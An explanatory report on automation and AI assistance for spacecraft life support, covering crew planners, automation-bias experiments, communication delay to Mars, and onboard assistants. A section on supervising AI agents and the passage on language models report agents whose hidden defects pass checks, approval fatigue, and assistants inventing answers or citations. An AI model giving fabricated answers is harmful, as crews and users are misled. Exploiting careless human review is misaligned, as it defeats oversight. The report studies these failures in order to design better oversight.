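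The schedule that Romie produced before the mission contained 162 activities and had an estimated 86.2% chance of success. That estimate covered only uncertainty about timing, not the possibility that an activity might fail outright. Bad weather cancelled an outing on the second day, and the crew had to reschedule most of that morning's work. At the end of each day, the crew entered what had happened, and Romie replanned the remaining days. The crew completed all eight projects, though they had to change several of them.

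The volunteers found Romie hard to learn. On a scale from −3 to +3, they rated its clarity at −0.22 before the mission and 1.19 at the end. Their rating of its efficiency fell from 1.16 before the mission to −0.66 on the fourth day, then recovered to 1.09. Each person spent 30 to 60 minutes a day using the program and answering the researchers' questions, which is considerable given that an earlier crew at the station had only about seven hours a day for science. Saint-Guillain and colleagues suggest giving the job to one crew member, which would save time but leave the others more dependent on that person.

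The Utah study measured opinions of the software and had no comparison group that planned by hand, so it cannot show how much Romie contributed to the crew's success. Its most useful finding for life support is that people need practice with a planner before they have to rely on it. A crew would find the software most frustrating if they first tried to reschedule during an emergency.

In HERA's next campaign, NASA raised the number of days that crews had to schedule themselves from four to eight. *Analog Astronaut Self-Scheduling in NASA's HERA Campaign 7* (2025) describes further research on the aid that marks forbidden times. NASA (2026) reported in January that Playbook was supporting a crew that had reached the 100th day of a simulated year on Mars.

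## Do people who rarely intervene still catch mistakes?

A crew that plans its own days gets regular practice with the planner, but nobody regularly practices diagnosing faults such as a stuck valve if the control agent handles almost all of them. Engineers in the water laboratory took months to become good at diagnosis, even though equipment there often failed. Operators of a more reliable system would have fewer chances to learn, and they would still have to take over when the agent couldn't handle a fault.

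### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave people the tasks nobody knows how to automate. Operators also have to watch the automation and take over when it fails, but they no longer do the everyday work that would have prepared them for both jobs.

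Operators who rarely intervene lose manual skill, among other things. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes the process swing around the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent months watching a screen may control the process like a beginner. The operator then has difficulty telling whether the swings come from a fault or from their own corrections.

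Operators also lose track of what the process is doing. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over at once must act on very little information. An engineer woken by a pager is in the same position, which is why DCI's summaries of past events were useful.

Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Some plants made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

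Automatic control can also hide a fault. If a cabin slowly loses oxygen, a control loop may keep the level steady by adding more and more oxygen, so the reading looks normal until the supply can't keep up. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to monitor for unusual trends and to fail in ways people could easily see.

Bainbridge calls the job left to operators "very boring but very responsible". At one automated plant, managers had to be present on the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual. Bainbridge's paper is mainly an argument, supported by examples and earlier studies. Later experiments tested parts of that argument, several of them using simulated life support.

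### A simulated cabin and a fallible assistant

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) used a computer simulation of a space capsule's air supply. Software keeps oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within their limits. From time to time a valve sticks, leaks or becomes blocked, or a sensor fails. An alarm comes on, and the operator must find the cause and choose the matching repair from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the operator controls the affected equipment by hand. If the operator chose the wrong repair, the fault remains.

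At the same time, the operator also has to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears about twice a minute. Most readings stay hidden until the operator clicks on them, and each then appears for ten seconds. The researchers could therefore record what each person had looked at before making a decision.

In the first experiment, 56 engineering students trained on the task and passed a test on it. The researchers divided them into four groups of 14. One group always worked without help. The others had aids with different degrees of automation, meaning how much of the noticing, diagnosing, deciding and acting the machine does:

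- The diagnosis aid named the fault and left the response to the operator.
- The advice aid also listed the actions to take, which the operator carried out.
- The action aid carried out the whole response once the operator confirmed it.

The experiment had five 40-minute blocks, with six regular faults in each. Everyone worked by hand in the first block. The three groups with aids used them in the next three blocks, then worked by hand again in the last. The aids correctly diagnosed all 18 regular faults in blocks two to four. At the end of the fourth block, the researchers added another fault, which the aids diagnosed wrongly. They had told participants that the aids were not perfect and that they should check the diagnoses.

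The aids helped a great deal when they were right. In the first block, the groups chose the correct repair on the first attempt for 81% to 87% of faults. That rose to about 100% with an aid, while the group without one averaged 91% over the same blocks. People with aids also reported less workload, especially those with the action aid.

| Aid | Average time to order the correct repair | Average time oxygen was out of range | People who followed the wrong diagnosis |
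|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 28.3 seconds | 142.5 seconds | 6 of 14 |
| Advice | 28.5 seconds | 137.6 seconds | 7 of 14 |
| Action | 20.9 seconds | 103.1 seconds | 5 of 14 |

All three aids supplied the same diagnosis, but people with the action aid diagnosed faults faster because they accepted it sooner. For the most complicated faults, properly checking the diagnosis required trying a control action and watching the result. People with the action aid usually looked at the readings but tended to skip this step.

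When participants returned to manual control in the last block, those who had used the action aid were slightly worse at keeping oxygen in range than they had been in the first block. Those who had used the diagnosis or advice aid were better, because they had gone on practising. No group became worse at finding faults. But the participants had used the aids for only two hours, and Manzey and colleagues warn that months or years of use could have a larger effect.

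### Looking without seeing

The wrong diagnosis misled 18 of the 42 people who had an aid. People without one did much better on the same fault, with 13 of 14 identifying it correctly.

This does not mean that the aids did more harm than good. Suppose that people with an aid are always right when it is right, and follow it 43% of the time when it is wrong. People without one get 9% of faults wrong. If the aid is wrong for a fraction *q* of all faults, the two error rates are equal when

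0.43 × *q* = 0.09

which gives a *q* of about 0.21. By this rough measure, an aid reduces the number of mistakes unless it is wrong about more than one fault in five. The sum treats all mistakes as equally serious, however, and an aid is most likely to be wrong about rare faults that its designers did not expect. Those may also be the most dangerous.

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it, even when other evidence contradicts it. Laziness accounts for less than half of these errors. Of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, but they spent no longer on each reading than they did when the aid was right. The people who caught the mistake slowed down when the readings did not fit the diagnosis.

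In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues had 88 students use the action aid. They stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis at the end, then asked what the student had seen. Eleven students had followed the aid. Six of them had not checked everything. The other five had, but four of those five could not correctly report the readings, including three who said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much lower. Only one student had understood the contradictory evidence and followed the aid anyway.

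These numbers are small, but the pattern matches the first experiment and resembles Bainbridge's description of operators who wrote down figures without noticing them. The pattern also makes oversight harder to audit, because a log of which readings an operator opened would have recorded a complete check for 16 of the 29 people who made the error in the two experiments.

### When more automation made recovery easier

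In an earlier experiment with essentially the same task, people with the most automated aid did not do worst when it failed, as we would expect them to if automation takes away practice and attention. *Automated fault-management in a simulated spaceflight micro-world* (Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues, 2002) compared three levels of support. At the low level, operators had a computerised guide to finding faults. At the medium level, software diagnosed the fault and recommended a recovery. At the high level, it also carried out the recovery, subject to the operator's approval or veto. In a tenth of the trials, the support failed completely and people had to find the fault themselves.

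The software made diagnosis faster and more accurate while it worked. When it failed, people slowed down more at the medium level of support than at the high level, which the researchers had not expected. They think people at the high level, who did not have to carry out recoveries, had used the time to examine faults, so they understood the system better and could manage without the software.

Manzey and colleagues found almost the reverse, since their action aid led people to check less. The timing of the repair may explain the difference. In the version that Lorenz and colleagues tested, the software waited for a fixed time before it acted, so operators gained nothing by approving quickly. In the later experiment, the repair began as soon as the operator confirmed it, so every check delayed it. Manzey and colleagues also point out that the different time pressure and strong practice effects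 make the earlier result hard to interpret.

If the waiting time is the reason, how software requests approval could matter as much as how much it automates. A fixed delay gives people a reason to look at the evidence, but because silence counts as approval, the software will also act when the operator is asleep or in another module. Requiring explicit consent avoids this but encourages operators to approve quickly.

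The two experiments also tested different kinds of failure. When software stops working altogether, the operator can easily notice and only has to do the job without it. When it gives a plausible wrong answer, the operator first has to notice the error. An operator could be good at handling one kind of failure and poor at handling the other.

### Sharing or supervising a procedure

Much of a crew's work is following procedures rather than diagnosing faults. In *Effect of Automating Procedural Work on Situation Awareness and Workload*, Schreckenghost, Holden and colleagues (2023) studied 27 people in a simulated planetary habitat. The participants used electronic procedures with steps that software could perform. *Procedure Automation* (Schreckenghost, Bell and colleagues, 2024) describes this way of dividing work for PRIDE. The participants did every step themselves, shared the steps with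 the software, or supervised while the software did them.

The researchers expected more automation to reduce situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. They measured how quickly and accurately participants answered questions about the situation. Neither speed nor accuracy differed significantly among the three ways of working. Workload was highest when people did everything by hand and lowest when they supervised. Even so, 56% preferred sharing the work, and 93% preferred some form of automation.

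This is encouraging for the adjustable procedures that NASA's engineers had proposed. But 27 people may be too few to detect a modest loss of awareness, and people who can answer questions about a habitat will not necessarily notice when the software makes a mistake. The preference for sharing may still be useful to designers, because a crew that chooses to do some of the steps will keep some practice, though it will have slightly more work.

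The effect of automation also depends on the operator's experience. For *Performance, Workload, and Situation Awareness in Manual and Automation-Aided Rendezvous and Docking*, Du, Niu and colleagues (2019) had 15 novices and 12 experts, four of them astronauts, dock a spacecraft in a simulator in Beijing. In half of the conditions the operator controlled both the position and the rotation of the craft, and in the other half software handled the rotation. The software made the novices' dockings much more accurate and reduced their workload. It did neither for the experts, whose accuracy fell by a small, statistically insignificant amount.

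The experts had spent at least 300 class hours on manual docking and had never used the automated version, so unfamiliarity may be part of the reason. The result still suggests that a trial with novices can overstate how much automation will help a trained crew.

### Does the trade-off hold for experts?

Single experiments of this size can easily disagree by chance. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the conclusion of their earlier meta-analysis of 18 experiments comparing different degrees of automation. With more automation, people performed better and had less work while everything functioned. When the automation failed, they performed worse, and their situation awareness was poorer. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. These declines were most likely when software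 not only analysed the situation but also began to choose what to do.

Critics doubt that this applies to real control rooms. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that only four of the 18 experiments included anyone other than students. One of those four used military personnel on a task outside their expertise. Jamieson and Skraaning found little sign of the trade-off in those four experiments.

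However, one of the four gives some support to the other side. As Manzey and colleagues describe it, Sarter and Schroeder tested commercial pilots with aids that warned of ice on the wings or tail. The pilots did better than unaided pilots when the aid was right and worse when it was wrong. Wrong information hurt their performance more when the aid also recommended a response. Training and experience did not protect them from bad advice, even though they could feel through the controls that it was wrong.

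The critics, Jamieson and Skraaning, then published their own test, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), in which licensed nuclear crews carried out realistic procedures in a full power plant simulator. The crews' situation awareness rose with the degree of automation. The predicted changes in workload and in how crews handled failures did not appear.

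Wickens and colleagues object on several grounds. The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine performance and handling failures. With only eight crews in each arrangement, it might have missed a real difference. The test of situation awareness asked how important various readings were, but an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The crews' own ratings also suggested they felt further out of the loop with more automation.

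Their most important objection is that a valve in the simulated plant failed to close while the software guiding the crew kept working. Good software should help a crew deal with a broken valve, but the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the software itself is wrong or stops. Jamieson and Skraaning answered the criticisms in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion.

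Wickens and colleagues make the stronger case about whether operators catch the software's mistakes. The nuclear experiment is good evidence that expert crews can use automated procedures and still handle a fault in the plant, but it provides little evidence about whether they would notice a fault in the procedures. The critics are right, though, that a result from students after a day's training is a poor basis for predicting how astronauts will behave. Wickens and colleagues themselves call the effect's relevance to complex workplaces an open question.

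### People who supervise AI agents

The same problem appears in recent studies of AI agents, which write programs or use websites for a person who is supposed to check the result.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made an automatic check fail, and sometimes had a defect that passed every automatic check. People readily spotted the defects that made a check fail, but they often missed the others while feeling highly confident. Some who missed a defect had made only general checks that could not have revealed it, and others had found evidence of it but misread it.

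In earlier interviews for the same project, several regular users of AI said they noticed their own carelessness only when something went visibly wrong. One had become more careful after an AI cited an article that did not exist. Another described long exchanges with an agent in which the person typed little more than "yes" or "no". Such a person is busy approving actions but is not examining them.

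Frequent requests for approval can make this worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. The same could happen with "consent" steps in spacecraft procedures. A crew member who has approved hundreds of harmless valve commands may approve a harmful one just as quickly. Procedure writers should therefore require consent only at steps where a person has something to judge.

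Effort also affects whether people correct mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI. They were less likely to correct its errors when a correction took extra work, and when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Similarly, participants in the cabin-air experiments checked less thoroughly as the faults became more complicated to verify.

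None of these newer studies involved life support, and a volunteer testing a program has less at stake than an astronaut. Participants also checked finished work instead of a running machine. Even so, people in both these studies and the older experiments were much better at responding to a visible failure than at finding a plausible mistake. This supports Bainbridge's advice that automation should fail obviously, though that advice can't help with mistakes the software can't detect.

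### Practice

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift or, if that is impractical, having them practice on a simulator. Operators can learn how a process generally behaves from a very simple simulator, but they need a realistic one to develop fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined, so operators also need training in general problem-solving. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators learn so little on the job.

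In the cabin-air task, people who kept carrying out repairs by hand got better at it, while those who only confirmed them did not. Everyone had to keep confirming or making diagnoses, and nobody got worse at that. This suggests that people need to practise the particular job they may have to take over, because watching software do it is unlikely to prepare them.

It is less clear how best to practise. In *Human Skill Maintenance in Complex Work Environments*, Sauer (1997) ran six experiments with another simulated life support system, some of them with space crews in mock missions. Sauer compared two training methods and found neither clearly better. The experiments covered sleep loss, isolation, noise and long breaks from the task. Performance on the main task rarely suffered, but people changed how they gathered information. A crew's results may therefore look normal after a long break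 even though its members have started to check less.

### Showing reasons

An operator who can see why software reached a decision should find it easier to spot a bad one. Bainbridge argued that if people have to monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must make those decisions by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if other methods would be more efficient.

The evidence that explanations help people catch errors is weak. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 people. In the first, the agent displayed a long record of its steps and its reasons for them. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer, although a person was supervising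 each one.

The second study compared three shorter displays. People found the most errors with the one that listed the task's requirements, and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's actions. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process, so an orderly account of the steps can make a mistake more convincing.

For the third study, the researchers built a new display that showed the requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster than people using the original display, but their accuracy was hardly different. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right. These figures are uncertain because the study had so few participants, but they give no reason to expect that explanations alone will prevent automation bias.

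A life-support planner should probably show its assumptions rather than list its steps. For example, a crew member can check the assumption that a tank holds 40 litres by looking at the tank. The software could show a diagnosis on the same screen as the two or three readings that might contradict it. That would make checking easier, but operators in the cabin-air task sometimes looked at such readings without taking them in.

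### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another idea is to make operators record their own diagnosis before the software shows its answer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* reports that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. The cabin-air results are consistent with this, since 13 of the 14 people who had to work out the misdiagnosed fault themselves got it right.

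Neither finding comes from a test of the remedy in a control room. Someone who reaches the right diagnosis may still abandon it when the software disagrees. Deciding first also loses most of the time that the aid would save. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with a computer's help, because they made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer as well. Deciding first makes most sense for faults that leave hours to respond, such as a failed water processor, and would be a poor rule for a rapid leak.

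### Rare planted faults

The best direct evidence supports letting people experience a software failure. In the second cabin-air experiment, half of the 88 participants received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When the software failed again at the end, 2 of these 44 people followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen it fail before. Between the start and the end, those who had seen the early failure also checked 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for the others.

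Bainbridge had warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Trust did fall sharply after the early failure, and it took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. But people kept checking carefully even after their trust had largely returned, which is what a designer would want. One failure was enough to keep them checking for a session of about two hours. The experiment did not test whether people stay alert for months, so it cannot show how often a crew would need a reminder.

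Planted faults carry risks that the experiment did not test. After two false alarms, the Prime engineer in the water laboratory learned to ask whether a fault was real before responding. A crew that expects drills might lose time in the same way, or mistake a real misdiagnosis for another test. Planted mistakes are safest in a training simulator that uses the same displays as the real equipment. If trainers want to surprise people during normal work, they can show a false diagnosis while the control agent keeps running the equipment on true readings, and reveal the test before any repair order reaches a valve.

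## Can a small crew do the work of mission control?

When a fault occurs on the International Space Station, specialists on the ground are usually looking at it too. They have far more data than the crew normally sees, and can speak up within seconds if an astronaut accepts a wrong diagnosis. Near Mars, sending a question and receiving the answer could take 40 minutes, so the crew would have to catch most urgent mistakes themselves.

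NASA's *Risk of Adverse Mission Outcomes Due to Earth Independent Human-Systems Operations*, updated in September 2025, warns that crews with less help from the ground may be unable to respond to unexpected critical malfunctions or carry out safety-critical procedures. NASA rates this risk as high for any Mars mission and for lunar missions longer than 30 days, according to *NASA's Identified Risk of Adverse Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human-Systems Integration Architecture* by Buckland, Parisi and colleagues.

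### What the ground loses as the delay grows

Parisi, Panontin and colleagues, in *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions*, went through records of Apollo and space station incidents and asked whether help would still have arrived in time if every message had been late. Wu, in *When Earth Is A Pale Blue Dot*, gives the scale that came out of this work:

| Round-trip delay | What passes from the ground to the crew |
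|---|---|
| About 3 seconds | Piloting, as in the Apollo landings |
| 5 to 10 seconds | Complex tasks, without live guidance |
| 1 to 5 minutes | Urgent decisions, such as restarting a critical system |
| About 10 minutes | Running the vehicle and tracing faults of unknown cause |

Only the first row has real missions behind it. The other thresholds are estimates.

Even a few seconds of communication delay can matter. Crews on the Moon can expect a round-trip delay of 5 to 14 seconds, compared with about 3 for Apollo, because NASA's communications network now adds more delay. During Apollo 16, mission control noticed loose straps on an astronaut's tool harness and told his partner to secure them before they snagged, a warning that might have been useless if it had arrived later.

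In a harder case, Apollo 13, controllers believed that a fuel cell had 18 minutes of power left, and the crew had to start up the lunar module and save their navigation data in that time. Transferring the data normally took about 20 minutes. Controllers shortened the procedure as they read it out, while answering questions from three astronauts, each doing something different. Parisi and colleagues think this exchange could have broken down with a lunar communication delay of 5 to 14 seconds.

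Near Mars, whether a crew can wait 40 minutes for a reply from Earth depends on which part of life support has failed. A crew member has about three hours with the fans off, so advice could still arrive in time. If a leak leaves 62 minutes of reserve, the crew would have only 22 minutes left after asking one question, even if ground control answered instantly. In *From Space to Street*, Vera (2025) proposes that ground control manage everything that isn't urgent and that the crew and onboard software handle the rest.

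### How often would a crew need urgent help?

Buckland and colleagues used past missions to estimate how often spacecraft have faults that need urgent diagnosis by experts. The space station has averaged about 1.7 a year over its lifetime, with three to four a year in the early "burn-in" phase, when defects in new equipment tend to appear. On 10 of the 11 crewed Apollo missions, the crew relied heavily on mission control's expertise to deal with a significant anomaly.

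Suppose that a Mars spacecraft had the station's average rate and that its faults were independent of one another. A three-year mission would have about 1.7 × 3 = 5.1 such faults, and the chance of having none would be

e^(−5.1) ≈ 0.006

or less than 1%. Over 30 days the chance of at least one would be about 13%, which fits NASA's own estimate of more than 10% for short missions. The real rate could be lower, because a Mars spacecraft would have less equipment than the station. It could also be higher, because much of that equipment would be new.

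Vera counts 660 station alarms of the class that calls for immediate action to prevent injury or damage. They average 29 a year, about 17 times the rate of faults needing urgent diagnosis, so most of them presumably had a known response. Software can help a crew with those by finding the right procedure, but the rarer faults are harder because nobody has written a procedure for them yet.

The station has more than 80 experts to deal with both kinds. According to Vera, they include over 50 operators and 30 engineers at consoles, with at least 20 more specialists on call. Flight controllers alone cover 22 disciplines.

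Four astronauts could not learn all of this before launch. Wu reports that station crews train for about ten months for each month in space. At that ratio, a three-year mission would need 30 years of training, and flight operations experts think NASA should plan for two years at most. The crew would therefore have to bring much of the specialists' knowledge with them as software and reference material.

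### The 2013 cooling failure, replayed on the way to Mars

On 11 December 2013, the pump in one of the station's two main cooling loops shut itself down because the loop had become too cold. *Extreme Problem Solving II*, by Parisi, McTigue and colleagues, reports that about 30 alarms sounded and roughly half of the station's equipment was at risk of overheating. Within minutes, controllers began a procedure to restart the pump. Others worked out which equipment to move to backup cooling and which to switch off. The astronauts continued with their normal work.

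Half an hour later, the loop was still colder than it should have been. Controllers had commanded a valve to route the fluid to bypass cooling entirely, but the valve had jammed. Engineers began searching its history and manufacturing data, which existed only on the ground. After 12 days of round-the-clock work, astronauts had to replace the pump module on a spacewalk.

Parisi and colleagues then reimagined the first two hours with a crew of four and a delay of 20 minutes each way. Two astronauts restart the pump, one carrying out the steps and the other checking them. The other two sort through the alarms and decide what to switch off. When the loop stays cold, the crew has to test the valve without help, because controllers would not send commands to a spacecraft whose current state they could not see.

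Equipment overheats if the pump stays off, but if the pump runs while the valve is jammed, the fluid can freeze a heat exchanger and cause a disastrous ammonia leak. An astronaut who looked only at the commands sent to the valve would conclude that the loop was safe. The water laboratory's software partly addressed this problem by waiting for a sensor to confirm each valve movement, which works only if the sensor measures the valve's true position.

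Suppose the crew restarts the pump as fast as Houston did, and controllers again recognise the problem from the readings taken at minute 30. Those readings reach Earth at minute 50, and the warning reaches the crew at minute 70. Unless the crew found the problem themselves, they would run a dangerously cold loop for those 40 minutes.

Parisi and colleagues call their timeline optimistic because it assumes the crew makes the right choice at every stage. Nobody has yet shown that four people could do this. The exercise is most useful for specifying software, which would need to sort 30 alarms by their likely cause and give the crew the engineering data that Houston had.

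### Seven months of crew control on the station

In *Demonstrating Autonomous Mission Operations Onboard the International Space Station*, Frank, Iverson and colleagues describe a NASA experiment, under way in January 2015, in which station crews took over some of mission control's work. With the help of new software, the crews managed two systems: an analyser that measures organic carbon in drinking water as a guide to its quality, and the station's 23 support laptops. They used the software 22 times over seven months.

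Each week, the software suggested which analyser tasks to schedule two weeks ahead, such as taking a sample or calibrating the machine. The crew could accept these suggestions, reject them or add others. After each analysis, the crew also judged whether the machine had worked properly and whether the water was within its usual range. If something looked wrong, they recommended what to do next. Flight controllers and engineers assessed the same runs and made their own scheduling requests, so the researchers could compare the two groups' decisions.

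The software for the analyser had three main parts. The fault finder had to detect a fault and then name its cause, so it has a score for each task.

| Part of the software | Its job | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler | Recommend tasks | 28 of 31 |
| Anomaly detector | Compare a run with earlier ones | 52 of 59 |
| Fault finder | Detect a fault | 59 of 59 |
| Fault finder | Name the cause | 57 of 59 |

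The crew judged the machine's condition correctly on 14 of 15 occasions. The machine had a problem on four of the 15, and the crew missed one of these problems. The first problem was a sample bag with too little water, which made the machine stop. The astronaut used the software to find the cause and told mission control the correct next step, without the back-and-forth questions that this failure had previously needed.

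Frank and colleagues report an 88% success rate for crew and software combined, but the figure is better read as the weakest part's score than as the share of problems that people and software solved together. The anomaly detector alone scored 88%, and in their conclusion they describe 88% as a level that the software exceeded across all its functions. Most of the 59 runs had no fault, which makes the score for naming causes look more impressive than it is. The software correctly diagnosed two of the four faults.

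The errors had several causes:

- **Scheduling:** One recommendation was wrong because nobody had sent the current schedule to the station, and another because mission control had moved a calibration check forward by a week. The third came from a design flaw. The scheduler looked only as far as the end of the week, so it asked for a sample on 30 January although one was already due on 2 February.
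- **Anomaly detection:** The detector raised five false alarms. It also missed two runs that the analyser had cut short, probably because the machine stopped recording data when it stopped working.
- **Diagnosis:** In one run the cause was a bad container of buffer solution, which the developers had never thought of as a possible fault. In another, a failure elsewhere had made the cabin hot, and the software wrongly diagnosed a fault in the analyser's chiller. It had no access to the cabin temperature.

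The bad buffer container also misled the crew. They correctly reported that something was wrong but, like the software, recommended looking for water leaks. A second opinion adds little when it is based on the same incomplete list of faults. The astronaut could add more in the case of the bag, because he or she could look at it.

The experiment covered a small part of the station. The two systems together had 183 readings and 277 possible faults, compared with about 170,000 readings and 13,000 faults for the whole station. Crews spent at most ten minutes a week on the two systems. They made little use of the laptop functions, and the researchers had no independent record of which laptop alerts were correct.

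Frank and colleagues say the experiment "conclusively demonstrated" that a crew can use such software to manage plans, monitor equipment and respond to faults. That is a fair conclusion for a slow instrument whose analyses take three hours, but it doesn't mean the same crew could handle 30 alarms at once. The software sometimes took six times longer to process data in orbit than it had on the ground. That delay hardly matters for a weekly water test but could make the software useless during a leak.

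### Daphne, an assistant for life support faults

A more demanding series of tests used Daphne-AT, an assistant that helps astronauts detect, diagnose and fix faults in life support equipment. Selva, Josan and colleagues (2022) describe the system in *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions*. Daphne receives live readings and searches a knowledge graph, a database whose several hundred entries and links connect each piece of equipment to its known faults, and each fault to the procedure for fixing it. The user can work through a graphical display or type questions in ordinary language.

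Josan, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Assistant for Spacecraft Anomaly Resolution*, tested a virtual assistant called Daphne in a laboratory with 12 people. According to Texas A&M Engineering, the participants were graduate students who worked in a virtual copy of NASA's HERA habitat. Each tried to resolve five faults with Daphne and five without. With Daphne, they resolved more faults, took less time and reported less mental workload. Their situation awareness did not change significantly, although early results had suggested it would improve.

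The researchers also tested Daphne in the real HERA, where eight crews of four, whose members included engineers and pilots, each stayed for 45 days. In the first mission, each crew member tackled six faults alone, three with Daphne and three without, and then the whole crew tackled six harder ones, split the same way. Across the eight crews, Daphne made no significant difference to how long people took.

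Selva suggests that the HERA crews had more training and more experience with the system. In the docking simulator in Beijing, automation similarly helped novices but not experts. Selva also points out that researchers can present only a limited number of different faults, so the crews may have learned the solutions and needed an assistant less. On a long voyage, Daphne would be most valuable for a fault that the crew last practised two years earlier, and a 45-day mission can't test that.

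Daphne's knowledge came largely from procedures that HERA crews already used. Daphne could speed up the response to a familiar carbon dioxide fault, but would probably help less with a pump failure complicated by a jammed valve. These studies measured speed, success, workload, awareness and trust. Those measures don't show whether a crew would notice if Daphne named the wrong fault. People were bad at noticing wrong diagnoses in the cabin-air experiments.

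### Language models that answer an astronaut's questions

A language model generates text by predicting which words are likely to come next. It can answer questions that nobody anticipated, which the older assistants could not, but it can also produce a false answer that sounds right, called a hallucination. *Towards a Reliable Offline Personal AI Assistant for Long Duration Spaceflight* (Bensch, Bensch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an astronaut on a spacewalk who asks how to repair a part and gets instructions that call for an unsuitable tool.

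Their paper proposes adding language models to METIS, a European system meant to take over much of the work of ground control. METIS divides that work among four programs. The first monitors the equipment and reports anomalies. The second compares each anomaly with past cases and looks for a response. If it finds one, the third changes the mission timeline and the fourth carries out the new plan. If the second program finds no response, METIS passes the problem to operators on the ground.

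Parts of METIS have been tested with real data from Columbus, the station's European laboratory, but the complete system was still in development in 2024. METIS sends operators only the problems it cannot match to an old case, so a wrong match could go straight into the plan without their review. Near Mars, a reply from Earth could take 48 minutes, based on the 24-minute one-way delay that Bensch and colleagues give. Faults that develop quickly would need a rule that sends them to the crew first.

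Bensch and colleagues recommend that software answering astronauts' questions retrieve relevant passages from manuals, write its answer from them and display the sources, so that the astronaut can check the answer against the manual. Ordinary retrieval works poorly with numbers and cannot read live data from the equipment, so they propose a knowledge graph to connect the manuals to that data.

In July 2025, the German Aerospace Center tried a form of retrieval with an astronaut on the space station. *NealAI* (Knestel, Mayershofer and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for the astronaut, who was controlling four robots on Earth. The language model ran on the ground. It sorted each question into one of five categories, retrieved information for that category and wrote an answer. It then checked whether the answer was on topic, but not whether it was true.

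The assistant answered the astronaut's prepared questions well. In the unscripted session that followed, it named the wrong robot as the fastest and made up an answer about realigning part of the display. It rejected the follow-up question "And how fast is that?" as irrelevant because it kept no record of the conversation. It did say that it lacked some information, such as which robot had the most cameras. The astronaut rated its knowledge of the mission at 3 on a scale from 0 to 6.

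In a larger test on the ground with simulated robots, a member of the research team read 387 answers and judged 76% of them correct and the rest wrong or incomplete. Many errors began when the software put a question in the wrong category. When this happened with questions about the control display, only 5% of the answers were right, because the model never received the information it needed. Giving the model more background about the robots before it chose a category helped with questions about robot actions but made it worse at sorting every other kind.

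A life support crew could use an assistant with that error rate only if it could check each answer quickly. NealAI used a fairly small model to suit the limited computing power of a spacecraft, and Knestel and colleagues planned to try a larger one. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but they would still need the right readings and manuals.

Tests of other assistants suggest that looking up information is the easier part of the job. UC Davis' *AI-Enabled Decision Support for EVA Operations* describes a benchmark of more than 600 tasks based on NASA spacewalks. Language models did well at retrieving procedures and much worse at planning several steps ahead or handling contingencies. NASA and Google have also built a medical assistant for crews without a doctor. The Jerusalem Post reports that physicians rated its diagnostic accuracy at 88% for an ankle injury, 80% for ear pain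 and 74% for flank pain.

Some language models already run in orbit. SpaceNews reported that Booz Allen Hamilton had one working on the International Space Station from July 2024, as an experiment in answering questions from instruction manuals. China's Tiangong station received an assistant called Wukong AI a year later, according to China Daily's *Space station crew gains AI assistant* (2025). One part runs on the station and helps with immediate problems, while another on the ground does deeper analysis, according to BOOM's *China Deploys AI Chatbot Wukong to Support Space Missions*. The crew used it in connection with a six-and-a-half-hour spacewalk. These deployments show that crews can have a language model on board, but not how often its advice is right.

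### Planning for a rover on Mars

NASA's Perseverance rover gives better evidence about planning far from Earth, though it has no crew to protect. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, report that the rover has used On Board Planner, a scheduling program and not a language model, since October 2023. Before then, people on Earth fixed the time of each activity in advance. The program adjusts the schedule according to conditions on Mars and how long each activity actually takes, and the rover spends much less time idle. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) puts the gain in scientific productivity at more than 10%.

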